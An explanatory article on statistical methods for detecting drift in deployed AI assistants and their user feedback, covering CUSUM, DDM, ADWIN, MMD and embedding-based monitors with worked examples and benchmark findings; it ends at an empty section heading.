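# Detecting shifts in deployed AI behaviour and in human feedback over time

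## What drift is and how it applies to a deployed AI system

Drift is a change over time in the probability distribution that produces a stream of data. Statisticians developed methods for detecting it in the twentieth century, largely for quality control in factories, and engineers now apply the same methods to deployed AI systems. For example, suppose users of an assistant give a thumbs-down to 4 percent of its responses in the first week of a month and 5 percent in the last week, though the company has released no new model. Some other part of the software may have changed and made the responses worse. Alternatively, the responses may be as good as ever, but new users have brought harder requests. It's also possible that the same people are sending the same requests and have become harder to please. The percentage would look the same in each case, but the right fix depends on the cause,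 and if people have only become harder to please, there may be nothing to fix.

### Kinds of drift

A data stream is a sequence of observations that arrives over time and has no fixed end. In the textbook setting, each observation pairs an input x, such as an email, with a label y, the correct answer for that input, such as "spam". In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) write p_t(x, y) for the distribution of the pair that arrives at time t, and count any change in it as drift. The distribution factors as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y), and the kinds of drift differ in which factor changes.

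Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, while p(y | x), the relation between inputs and correct answers, stays the same. For example, an assistant receives more algebra questions during exam season, but the correct answers to those questions don't change.

The mix of labels, p(y), can also change, which statisticians call label shift. Suppose a filter sorts requests into harmful and harmless, and the harmful share rises from 1 percent to 3 percent while harmful requests keep their usual wording. If a phrase occurs in half of harmful requests and 1 percent of harmless ones, the filter should raise its estimate of the chance that a request with that phrase is harmful from 34 percent to 61 percent.

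Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. For example, an election can change the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" even though the question is worded the same way. A model that learned the old answer keeps giving it, and the error can't be detected from the prompts alone.

These kinds of drift overlap (the label-shift example also changes p(y | x), as the two percentages show), and the terms for them vary. Cerqueira and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in p(x, y) and "real drift" for a change in p(y | x). *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists at least seven names for a change in p(y | x), including conditional shift and population drift. Distinguishing a change in p(x) from a change in p(y | x) matters because inputs alone can reveal the first, whereas the second typically shows up only in labels, which most classical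 detectors need.

Drift also varies in its timing. Sudden drift happens between one observation and the next, as when a company swaps one model for another overnight. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a while, and a growing share of observations comes from the new one, as in a staged release that sends 5 percent of traffic to a new version, then 20 percent, then all of it. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) points out that observations from the new source are easy to mistake for random noise early in such a transition. Many authors use a separate term, incremental drift, for a single distribution that moves steadily away from where it began. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of credit card fraud, whose patterns change over time.

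Recurring drift is change that goes away and comes back. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) gives the example of public transport, which people use differently on working days and at weekends. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines drift more narrowly as unforeseeable change, which excludes predictable patterns such as hotter weather every summer. This narrower definition is useful for monitoring. An assistant that office workers use will receive different prompts every Saturday, so a monitor that compares Saturday with Friday will raise an alarm every week. Comparing Saturday with earlier Saturdays avoids these false alarms.

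### Prompts, responses and feedback

In the textbook setting y is the truth. For a deployed assistant it is more useful to let y be the response, since the question is whether the system's behaviour has changed. Write x for what the user sends, y for what comes back, and f for the feedback: a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or, most often, nothing. The distribution of one interaction at time t is then

p_t(x) × π_t(y | x) × h_t(f | x, y).

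Here p_t(x) describes the prompts, π_t(y | x) describes how the whole system responds to a given prompt, and h_t(f | x, y) describes how people react to a given response. A change in p_t alone is covariate shift. A change in π_t is concept drift in the system's behaviour, because the same prompts now get different responses. A change in h_t is concept drift in the feedback, because the same responses now get different reactions. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) divides the record of an interaction in nearly the same way and argues that drift in large language model systems is broader than in classical prediction problems, because it can also come from changes in document retrieval, external tools or refusal policy.

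The thumbs-down rate is the sum of this product over all prompts and responses, so it combines three unknown functions into one number and hides their separate values. Suppose, for example, that users send two kinds of prompt, questions and tasks, and that the assistant gives a flawed response to 10 percent of questions. Suppose also that users never give a thumbs-down to a good response.

| Situation | Share of prompts that are tasks | Flawed responses among tasks | Share of flawed responses users mark down | Thumbs-down rate |
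|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 50% | 30% | 20% | 4% |
| More tasks arrive | 75% | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| System gets worse at tasks | 50% | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Users get stricter | 50% | 30% | 25% | 5% |
| Fewer tasks arrive, system gets much worse at them | 25% | 50% | 20% | 4% |

The worrying case is the bottom row, where the system now fails on half of all tasks, up from 30 percent, but the thumbs-down rate has not changed, because people are sending fewer tasks.

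Prompts do shift by amounts like these. The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent to over 70 percent in a year, according to a United Nations University summary, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The underlying study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), separates "Asking" (seeking information or advice) from "Doing" (having the model carry out a task). It reports that Asking is growing faster and gets better feedback from users, in a passage quoted by National Review. Average ratings could therefore rise without any improvement in the model, and that rise could hide a decline in its performance.

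It also matters whether drift comes from a change in who the users are or from a change in how individual users behave. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that overall trends on Microsoft's Bing Copilot came from differences between users who joined at different dates, not from changes within individual users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later study with the same main title as the one by Chatterji and colleagues, compared users' first three active months with their last three in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The share of "Expressing" conversations, which neither seek information nor set a task, rose by between 9.6 and 16.2 percentage points depending on the country. Users who began in 2022–23 and users who began in 2024 changed in almost the same way at the same calendar dates. Following a fixed group of users would therefore remove most of the drift in the Copilot data but leave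 much of it in the ChatGPT data.

Feedback can shift without any change of opinion. A company that moves the thumbs-down button, or starts to show a pop-up survey, changes who answers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that a participant at a monitoring workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, warned that people are likely to ignore such pop-ups, or that only the unhappy will respond. Events in the outside world can also change h_t. After the election in the earlier example, the same answer to the same question gets more thumbs-downs from people whose standards have not changed.

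The three factors also influence one another. Xie stresses that users adapt to the responses they have received. If an assistant begins to refuse medical questions, people may stop asking them, and the overall refusal rate then falls back towards normal even though the assistant would still refuse such questions.

### How a model with frozen weights can behave differently

Freezing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, fixes only one part of π_t. Most products place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's message, and many also insert retrieved documents or tool output. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that a revised prompt template or an updated document collection can alter behaviour with no visible change to the product's code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*,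 three changes in the software around the model made a coding assistant worse in the spring of 2026, and the company's own tests missed them at first. Users also change what the model is connected to. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, observed that users of OpenAI's coding agent were connecting more external tools to it over time.

Customers who use a model through an API, the interface through which their software sends it requests, may not know whether the model's weights are fixed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers update weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address to which customers send requests.

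The least obvious source of change is the serving software, which runs the model on its hardware. Computers round numbers, so if a change to this software alters the order in which numbers are added, the sum can differ slightly. This slightly changes the probabilities of the next token (a word or piece of a word). When two tokens are nearly tied, the model can pick the other one and generate the rest of the text from there.

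Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured how much a model's results depend on the program that serves it. They ran five models on five serving programs and a reference implementation, with the same weights, prompts and hardware, and had each model always take its most probable token. One small reasoning model solved 78.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference implementation and 61.9 percent on the serving program Ollama. This gap is an extreme case. Without Ollama it shrinks to about 5 points, and a larger model varied by less than a tenth of a point on the same problems. The small model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts also varied by 8.9 percentage points across the programs. Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to default settings that an operator can correct and partly to rounding.

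Smaller adjustments can also change a model's output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) kept the same serving program and changed only the routine that computes attention, one step of the model's arithmetic, and the generated text changed on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. Traffic can slightly change the output too, even when the weights are identical, because servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how many people are waiting. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), moving a prompt from a batch of one to a batch of 50 changed the model's first choice of token on 1.0 percent of prompts.

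Most of these differences are probably harmless, since two differently worded answers can be equally good. A monitor has to track something people care about, such as the rate of refusals or errors, because one that raised an alarm at every change of wording would be useless.

### What detectors share, and what they trade

Detectors have the same basic parts, whatever quantity they monitor. The reference sample is earlier data that represents normal operation. The statistic is a number, recomputed as data arrive, that measures how far recent data lie from the reference. The detector raises an alarm when the statistic first exceeds a threshold. Xie writes the alarm time as τ = inf{t ≥ 1 : W_t > b}, where W_t is the statistic at time t and b is the threshold. For the assistant, the reference might be the ratings from a month that engineers have checked by hand, and the statistic might be the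 difference between that month's thumbs-down rate and the rate over the latest thousand responses.

If a fault was already present when the company collected the reference sample, it will be counted as normal behaviour. Updating the reference with recent data creates another problem, because the reference will shift along with any drift that is slow enough. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether anyone had established baselines at all, and called for agreed thresholds for deviation from them.

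The threshold sets a trade-off between the false alarm rate and detection delay. The false alarm rate is how often a detector reports a change when nothing has changed. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) defines it as one divided by the average run length, which is the mean number of observations before an alarm in a stream that never changes. Detection delay is the number of observations, or the time, between a change and the alarm.

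A simulated stream illustrates the conflict between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms. The stream's mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have caught the change sooner but also set off a false alarm at observation 112.

No detector escapes this. When the permitted false alarm rate α is small, the average delay, for a change that comes at the least favourable moment, cannot be much less than

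|log α| / D(f₁ || f₀),

where f₀ and f₁ are the distributions before and after the change. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(f₁/f₀) over observations from the new distribution. It is large when the new data look very different from the old.

The formula gives rough detection times for the assistant. If the company accepts one false alarm per 10,000 responses, a rise in the thumbs-down rate from 4 to 5 percent takes at least about 7,600 responses to detect, while a rise from 4 to 8 percent takes about 570. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer increases the 7,600 only to about 11,400, because the formula uses the logarithm of the false alarm rate.

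These figures are optimistic because they assume that the company knows both distributions and that the observations are independent. In practice, one annoyed user can leave twenty thumbs-downs in an afternoon. Rarer behaviours also take more responses to detect. A rise from 0.4 to 0.5 percent, which is the same proportional increase from a tenth of the level, takes about 79,000 responses to detect, and many of the behaviours that developers most want to catch are rarer than that.

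## Detectors that watch the error rate

Suppose someone checks every response an assistant gives and records 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. Most classical drift detectors work on a stream of verdicts like this and raise an alarm when 1s become more frequent. They don't need the prompts or access to the model, but each verdict must arrive before the next prediction, which people who oversee AI systems can seldom arrange.

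In the worked example below, the assistant gets 10 percent of the first 1,000 cases wrong and 15 percent of later cases wrong. The detection delays assume that errors arrive at exactly these average rates. In a real stream, chance would make the same detector sometimes much faster and sometimes much slower.

### CUSUM and the Page–Hinkley test

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a scheme for inspecting factory output that is now known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. CUSUM keeps a running score of how much better the recent verdicts fit the new error rate than the old one:

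S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln(f₁(x_t) / f₀(x_t))).

Here x_t is the verdict on case t, f₀ gives its probability at the old error rate and f₁ at the new one. An error is 1.5 times as likely at 15 percent as at 10 percent, so each error adds ln(1.5), or 0.405. A correct answer is slightly less likely at the new rate, so it adds ln(0.85/0.90), or −0.057. About seven correct answers cancel one error, so the score tends to fall at the old rate, where there are nine correct answers for every error. At the new rate there are fewer than six, and the score grows by about 0.012 per case on average. With a threshold of 5, the alarm comes after roughly 400 cases.

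Without the floor at zero, the score would fall to about −11 over the first 1,000 cases, and after the change it would need about 900 cases just to get back to zero.

If the error rate never changes, a threshold of 5 produces a false alarm about once in 13,000 cases, by the standard approximation (e⁵ − 5 − 1)/0.0109, where 0.0109 is the average fall per case. For that false alarm rate, the formula |log α| / D, given earlier as a floor on the delay, gives a delay of about 770 cases, nearly twice what CUSUM needs. The formula becomes accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare, and it greatly overestimates the delay for small changes at ordinary settings. For a rise in the thumbs-down rate from 4 to 5 percent, with one false alarm per 10,000 responses, a CUSUM designed for exactly that change would need about 1,500 responses, not the 7,600 the formula gives.

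CUSUM stores a single number, so it needs almost no memory or computation. If the operator knows the error rates before and after the shift, no detector with the same false alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay. But operators rarely know the new rate in advance, and CUSUM typically fails for this reason. The score in the example rises on average only if the true error rate exceeds about 12.4 percent. If errors went from 10 to 12 percent, the score would keep drifting back to zero, and CUSUM would raise an alarm only after an unusual run of errors.

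The Page–Hinkley test is a variant that needs no guess at the new rate. For each verdict, it subtracts the running average and a small tolerance δ, then adds the result to a cumulative sum. It raises an alarm when the sum has climbed more than λ above its lowest point. According to *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026), the expected delay after a sudden rise of Δe in the error rate is about λ/(Δe − δ). With δ = 0.005 and λ = 50, detecting the rise from 10 to 15 percent takes 50/0.045, or about 1,100 cases.

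That formula treats the old average as fixed, but in the usual version of the test the average also includes the new cases. In the example, the average has reached 12.5 percent by 1,000 cases after the change. This halves the gap that the test is adding up, so the real delay is longer. A long history before the change reduces this problem.

### DDM

The drift detection method, or DDM, dates from 2004. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, wanted to know when a classifier that learns from a stream should throw away its old training data. DDM computes p, the share of errors among all i cases since the last reset, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was at its lowest. After at least 30 cases, two thresholds apply:

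- warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 s_min
- drift: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

DDM saves incoming cases from the warning onward. If the statistic then reaches the drift level, DDM retrains the classifier on the saved cases alone. If the error rate falls instead, the classifier continues as before.

In the example, p_min is 0.10 at case 1,000 and s_min is 0.0095, so DDM warns when p + s reaches 0.119 and alarms at 0.129. Because p is an average over the whole history, it rises slowly. The warning comes about 250 cases after the change, and the alarm after about 700. If the change had come after 10,000 good cases instead of 1,000, the alarm would have taken about 1,400 cases. A long stable period makes DDM slower, even though it makes the old error rate easier to estimate.

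DDM also triggers more easily than its thresholds of two and three standard deviations suggest. At its lowest point, p + s is already one standard deviation above p_min, so a rise of one more triggers a warning and a rise of two more triggers an alarm. DDM repeats the comparison after every case, always against the lowest point so far, which is low partly by chance. The 99 percent confidence that Gama and colleagues attach to the drift level therefore can't hold over a long stream.

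Gama and colleagues reported good results for DDM. They tested three learning algorithms on eight artificial datasets in which the correct rule changed every 1,000 cases. On the dataset called STAGGER, a decision tree finished with 26.5 percent errors without DDM and 1.6 percent with it. A perceptron, a much simpler model, gained little on most datasets and got slightly worse on three. On Australian electricity prices, a tree trained on all the data had an error rate of 18.7 percent on the last day. DDM reduced this to 10.4 percent, which equalled the lowest rate they found by trying 134 training periods.

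These experiments, however, judge a detector by the accuracy of the retrained model. Cerqueira and colleagues point out that this mixes up the quality of the detector with the model's ability to adapt. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) also describes accuracy as a potentially misleading metric in drift research.

### EDDM

The early drift detection method, or EDDM, which Baena-García and colleagues published in 2006, measures the number of cases between consecutive errors. When a system gets worse, errors come closer together. EDDM computes the mean p′ and standard deviation s′ of these distances and stores the largest value of p′ + 2s′ so far. According to scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift detection.EDDM*, the method warns when p′ + 2s′ falls below 95 percent of that maximum and reports a change below 90 percent. The implementation described in the R package heimdall's *Adapted Early Drift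 Detection Method (EDDM) method* waits for at least 30 errors first.

At a 10 percent error rate, the mean distance between errors is 10 cases, the standard deviation is about 9.5, and p′ + 2s′ is about 29. At 15 percent, p′ + 2s′ is about 19. Because the calculation covers all errors since the last reset, the value falls gradually after the error rate rises. It drops below 90 percent of its old level after about 54 new errors, or 360 cases, which is a little faster than CUSUM.

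This speed makes EDDM prone to false alarms. After 100 errors, chance alone typically moves p′ + 2s′ by about 12 percent, which is more than the 10 percent drop that counts as a change. Reducing that variation to 4 percent would take about 900 errors. Since EDDM compares the current value with its highest value so far, an early lucky streak can also set a level that ordinary performance never reaches again. A recent survey, *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), favours EDDM over DDM for moderately gradual changes and DDM for sudden ones, and attributes EDDM's false alarms to its sensitivity to noise.

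### ADWIN

The detectors above require the user to choose how large a change to look for or how much history to use. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) chooses the length of history from the data. In *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) proved bounds on its rates of false alarms and missed changes. Many related methods lacked such bounds.

ADWIN keeps a window of recent verdicts and considers ways of cutting it into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. If the two error rates differ by more than a limit ε, it reports a change and discards old cases. In the basic version the limit is

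ε = √(ln(4/δ′) / (2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

The confidence setting δ′ is the permitted error probability δ divided by the number of cases in the window, to allow for the many possible cuts. With δ = 0.002 and 1,000 cases on each side of the cut, δ′ is 0.000001, m is 500 and ε is about 0.12. An error rate of 10 percent would therefore have to rise to about 22 percent to exceed the limit, and the detector would normally miss a rise to 15 percent.

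With only 1,000 old cases, the limit stays above 0.08 however many new ones arrive, so more data after the change wouldn't be enough to detect a difference of five percentage points. That would take about 6,850 cases on each side. The limit is this high because it has to hold for any data between 0 and 1, including data far more variable than a stream with 10 percent errors. A tighter version uses the variance in the window, but it lowers the limit only to about 0.10 for two parts of 1,000 cases each.

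ADWIN makes few false alarms on a stable stream but is slow to report small changes. Its window grows while nothing changes, which gives the test more statistical power, and software can store the window in compressed form. *The Blind Spot Paradox* reports that the Python library River saves computation by running the test only once every 32 cases by default.

### Why gradual change is harder

Suppose the company releases the faulty version in stages, so that the error rate rises steadily from 10 to 15 percent over 2,000 cases. For the first 940 cases the error rate is below 12.4 percent, so the CUSUM score still tends to fall. The alarm comes roughly 1,900 cases after the rise begins, compared with about 400 after a sudden change, and by then the error rate is close to 15 percent.

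DDM does worse still, raising an alarm about 2,450 cases after the rise starts. The standard deviation s shrinks as cases accumulate, so p + s keeps setting new minimums during the first part of the rise, and the early deterioration becomes part of the baseline. ADWIN has a related problem, because any cut leaves some cases from partway through the rise on one side or the other, which reduces the difference between the two error rates.

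Researchers have also paid less attention to slow changes than to abrupt ones. Most work on drift detection assumes that labels are available and the drift is abrupt, as the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) observes. Only one of the eight artificial datasets that Gama and colleagues used to test DDM had gradual drift. On that dataset, DDM cut the decision tree's error rate from 20.5 to 10.9 percent, but the neural network's only from 23.3 to 22.5 percent.

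### What benchmarks have found

Recent benchmarks place changes at known points in a stream and count alarms directly. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten detectors at default settings on 16 datasets. The verdicts came from a simple classifier in nine configurations. The overall score was the product of the share of changes detected, the share of alarms that were true, and a measure of speed.

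No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN detected the most changes and was among the fastest, but was more prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM had few false alarms but were slow. Datasets with gradual drift were mostly the hardest. This may be partly because an alarm counted only if it came within a fixed number of cases after the marked drift point. Cerqueira and colleagues instead start counting at the end of a gradual change, which gives slow detectors more time.

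The choice of classifier can matter as much as the choice of detector. In a preliminary test on one dataset with gradual changes, DDM averaged 238,456 cases between false alarms and missed 70 percent of changes when paired with a naive Bayes classifier. With a decision tree that learns from streams, it averaged 1,408 cases between false alarms and missed 40 percent of changes. A false alarm rate measured on one system may therefore be of little use for another.

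Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, judged DDM much more harshly. Oda used four kinds of artificial stream, each 20,000 cases long and run ten times. In two of them, SEA and STAGGER, the correct rule changed halfway through. In the third only the inputs changed, and in the fourth nothing changed. The results at default settings were as follows:

| Detector | Runs with a false alarm | Changes missed | Delay when detected (cases) |
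|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on SEA | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| EDDM | 100% | not reported | not reported |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |

DDM raised an alarm in 80 percent of runs on the streams where nothing changed. Gama and colleagues had reported no alarms on a census dataset with no expected drift and took this as evidence that DDM resists false alarms, but a single dataset is weak evidence for that.

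Oda then adjusted each detector to give no false alarms on stable streams. DDM and EDDM still gave false alarms at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley avoided them only at a threshold that missed every change in SEA. The comparison used only ten runs per stream, and Oda was promoting a rival method, which made no errors in it. But the results for EDDM and ADWIN agree with the arithmetic above. In a separate part of the study, the SEA change lowered an unadapted model's accuracy by about six percentage points, close to the five in the worked example. ADWIN's limit is too wide for it to detect a change of that size quickly.

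Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets, shuffling the data to remove existing drift and then inserting abrupt and gradual changes of four kinds. They chose each detector's settings on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, and the detectors performed significantly better than with their default settings. The best were SEED, STEPD and ABCD, though ABCD monitors the inputs rather than the errors. Shuffling also removes daily cycles and bursts of related cases, so a live system would probably produce more false alarms than these experiments suggest.

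Very short streams are even harder. In *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023), Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues built streams from six blocks of 250 cases and looked for alarms when the correct rule changed. With a nearest-neighbour classifier on electricity data, DDM raised alarms in an average of 5.4 of the 7 half-blocks that did not follow a change. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes detected, was 0.18. A detector that reported every change, including changes in the inputs alone, and raised no other alarms would have scored 0.33.

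This test is unusually severe because a block of 250 cases is shorter than any of the delays in the worked example. False alarms also harmed systems that retrain automatically. When Hinder and colleagues reset classifiers at intervals on streams with no drift, average accuracy fell as the resets became more frequent.

### A change in errors is different from a change in the distribution

Even with perfect labels, the error rate can stay the same while the correct answers change. Suppose a filter makes 100 mistakes in every 1,000 requests, and a new policy reverses the correct verdict on 50 requests that it used to get wrong and 50 that it used to get right. The filter still makes 100 mistakes, but half of them are new and may be much more serious. If the new mistakes are scattered through the stream like the old ones, none of the detectors above can detect the change.

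A model's loss measures how wrong its answers are, and the error rate is one example. Loss can also rise when retraining would not help. If the labels become noisier, every model's loss rises, but the best model may be the same as before. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* that, when the lowest achievable loss stays constant, a change in loss is a reliable sign that a model needs retraining. Without that condition, the loss can change when the model doesn't need retraining, or stay the same when it does.

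A change in the inputs can also raise the error rate, for example when an assistant starts to receive harder tasks. In the 2022 experiments, covariate shift alone significantly reduced accuracy for nearly every combination of eight model types and eleven datasets. An alarm from an error detector therefore does not identify the cause. Oda calculated the effect of retraining anyway. On the stream where only the inputs had changed, it used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4 to 89.6 percent.

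Whether it is enough to watch the error rate depends on what the operator wants to know. Iovine and colleagues treat only a rise in errors as worth acting on, and for an operator who has promised customers a certain error rate, a rise is a real problem even if harder prompts caused it. An unchanged total is more troubling for oversight, because a system could replace many trivial mistakes with the same number of dangerous ones. Separate detectors for each topic or level of severity would catch some of these changes, but each would have less data and so take longer to detect a shift, and running more detectors would raise the chance of a false alarm.

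Hinder and colleagues used a counting argument in a 2023 paper to prove that some changes would escape any detector that relies on the best model and its loss. Suppose there are nine possible inputs on a line, and a model can only choose a cut-off and call everything above it harmful. The correct verdicts can form 2⁹, or 512, patterns. But there are only ten distinct cut-offs and ten possible numbers of mistakes, from zero to nine, so there are at most 100 combinations. At least two patterns must therefore share the same best cut-off and the same number of mistakes. If the correct verdicts change from one of these patterns to the other, the best model and its error rate stay the same.

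The general result uses the VC dimension d of a class of models, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For any finite d, a set of more than 4(d + 1) inputs allows such a hidden switch. A hidden switch requires more inputs when the class is more flexible, but a more flexible class also needs more data to learn from, which slows detection.

Models that adapt automatically can also prevent an outside monitor from detecting a change. *The Blind Spot Paradox* describes this problem in adaptive random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Each tree has its own ADWIN detector, and a new tree replaces it as soon as that detector confirms a change. If the replacement reduces errors before an outside Page–Hinkley test reaches its threshold, the test raises no alarm.

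Detecting a change in p(y | x) is also statistically hard, because a test must compare correct answers for the same input at different times, and the same input seldom recurs in a stream of varied inputs. Hinder and colleagues showed that this amounts to testing whether labels and time are independent given the input, and statisticians have proved that no useful test of this kind works for every distribution. Detecting a change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels is easier, and some methods succeed for any distribution given enough data. Hinder and colleagues therefore recommend looking for this broader change first, and only then testing whether it includes a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

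## Detectors that work without labels

Every detector described so far needs a label for each case, and labels are expensive. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) estimates the cost of checking a hate-speech filter on Twitter, which then carried about 500 million tweets a day. Labelling 0.5 percent of them would take about 350 workers and $50,000 every day. An operator can avoid most of this cost by looking for changes in data that the system already records, such as the inputs and the model's outputs.

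### Comparing old data with new

A two-sample test compares the reference sample with a recent window and measures how unlikely a difference as large as theirs would be if both came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number per case, such as the length of a prompt. For every length, it finds the share of prompts in each sample at or below that length. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 50 percent of old prompts have 40 words or fewer, compared with 57 percent of new ones, and no other length gives a bigger gap, the statistic is 0.07. With 1,000 prompts in each sample, chance alone produces a gap above 0.061 about 5 percent of the time, so 0.07 counts as a change.

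Testing many features of prompts separately causes two problems. With 100 unrelated features and a false alarm rate of 5 percent per test, at least one false alarm is almost certain. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted rate by the number of tests. Here it raises the gap needed for an alarm from 0.061 to 0.091, which makes real changes harder to detect. Separate tests also miss changes in how features combine. Suppose half of all prompts are long, half are in French, and length is unrelated to language. If all the French prompts later become long and all the others short, half are still long and half are still in French, so separate tests of length and language can't detect the change.

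Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares all the features at once. It uses a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two cases are. A common choice is

k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on σ. For old cases x₁, …, x_n and new cases z₁, …, z_n, the estimate is

MMD² = [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(z_i, z_j) − (2/n²) Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, z_j).

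This is the average similarity among old cases, plus the average similarity among new cases, minus twice the average similarity between old and new cases. If nothing has changed, an old case resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the total is close to zero. If the average were 0.60 within each sample and 0.50 between them, the total would be 0.20. With this kernel and unlimited data, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it can in principle detect any change in the inputs, including the one with the French prompts.

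A program usually decides whether an MMD value is suspiciously large by pooling the two samples, splitting the pool at random many times and recomputing MMD for each split. This is slow because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the sample size. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) divide the data into batches instead. They measure the distance from each batch of training data to a batch of reference data and to a batch of new data, then apply a standard t-test to the differences, which makes the random splits unnecessary. With 5,000 cases in 50 batches of 100, measuring one set of distances takes 500,000 cross-sample pairs instead of 25 million. In their simulations on artificial data, batching was better at detecting changes for a given amount of computing.

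An operator can also train a classifier to distinguish old data from new. The discriminative drift detector, D3, marks every reference case as "old" and every recent case as "new", trains a simple classifier on part of the mixture and tests it on the rest. The marks depend only on when each case arrived, so nobody has to label the data by hand. If nothing has changed, the classifier should do no better than chance. On 1,000 test cases, half of them old, chance gives an accuracy of 50 percent with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so an accuracy of 55 percent would be strong evidence of a change. An engineer can then inspect the classifier to find out which features distinguish the new data from the old. However, a linear classifier, which D3 normally uses, will mostly miss a change in which the data spread out evenly around the same average.

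*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) tested D3 and six other label-free detectors on eleven real data streams. Only one stream had known change points with stable periods between them. It contained sensor recordings of insect wingbeats, which its creators had ordered by temperature to produce five abrupt changes. D3 had by far the best overall score, which combined speed, missed changes and false alarms, but it missed three of the five changes. It scored well because it gave a false alarm only about once in 20,700 cases and, when it detected a change, did so after about 92 cases.

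The detector BNDM, which tests each feature separately, detected all five changes. It took about 146 cases to detect a change and gave a false alarm about once in 4,900 cases. Someone responsible for catching dangerous changes would probably prefer BNDM, despite its lower overall score. Both results come from the best settings that Lukats and colleagues found on the same stream, so an operator who had to choose settings in advance should expect worse results.

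### Making text comparable

These tests need numbers, so prompts must first be converted into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embeddings of requests for pasta and pizza recipes would be close together, and that of a question about tax law would be far from both.

Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, used embeddings to build a drift monitor for the company Fiddler AI. The monitor sorts the reference embeddings into clusters of nearby texts and records the share of texts in each. It then assigns each new text to the nearest cluster and compares the new shares with the old ones using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two sets of shares from their midpoint. The divergence runs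 from 0 for identical shares to 0.69 for no overlap. If three clusters held 50, 30 and 20 percent of old prompts and hold 40, 30 and 30 percent of new ones, the divergence is about 0.008.

Gupta and colleagues compared six ways of producing embeddings on newsgroup posts, online comments and Amazon food reviews. They created drift in the posts and comments by changing the mix of categories, and compared reviews from 2006 and 2007 with those from later years. Word2Vec, an older method based on single words, was consistently insensitive to drift. BERT, an early language model, and TF-IDF, which only counts words, did well in some tests and badly in others. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI embedding models all did well, though none was always best. Adding clusters made the monitor more sensitive until there were between six and ten, and longer embeddings helped up to a length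 of about 256 numbers.

These models are now old, and their ranking matters less than two limitations of the method. A monitor that counts texts per cluster can't detect a change inside a cluster. If one cluster holds medical questions, and people stop asking about headaches and start asking about overdoses, each cluster's share of the texts may not change. The embedding model must also stay fixed, because replacing it would change every embedding and look like a huge shift in the prompts. An operator can avoid clusters by applying MMD or a classifier test directly to the embeddings, and the kind of batching that Tan and colleagues later proposed reduces the computation this requires.

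### Watching the model instead of the data

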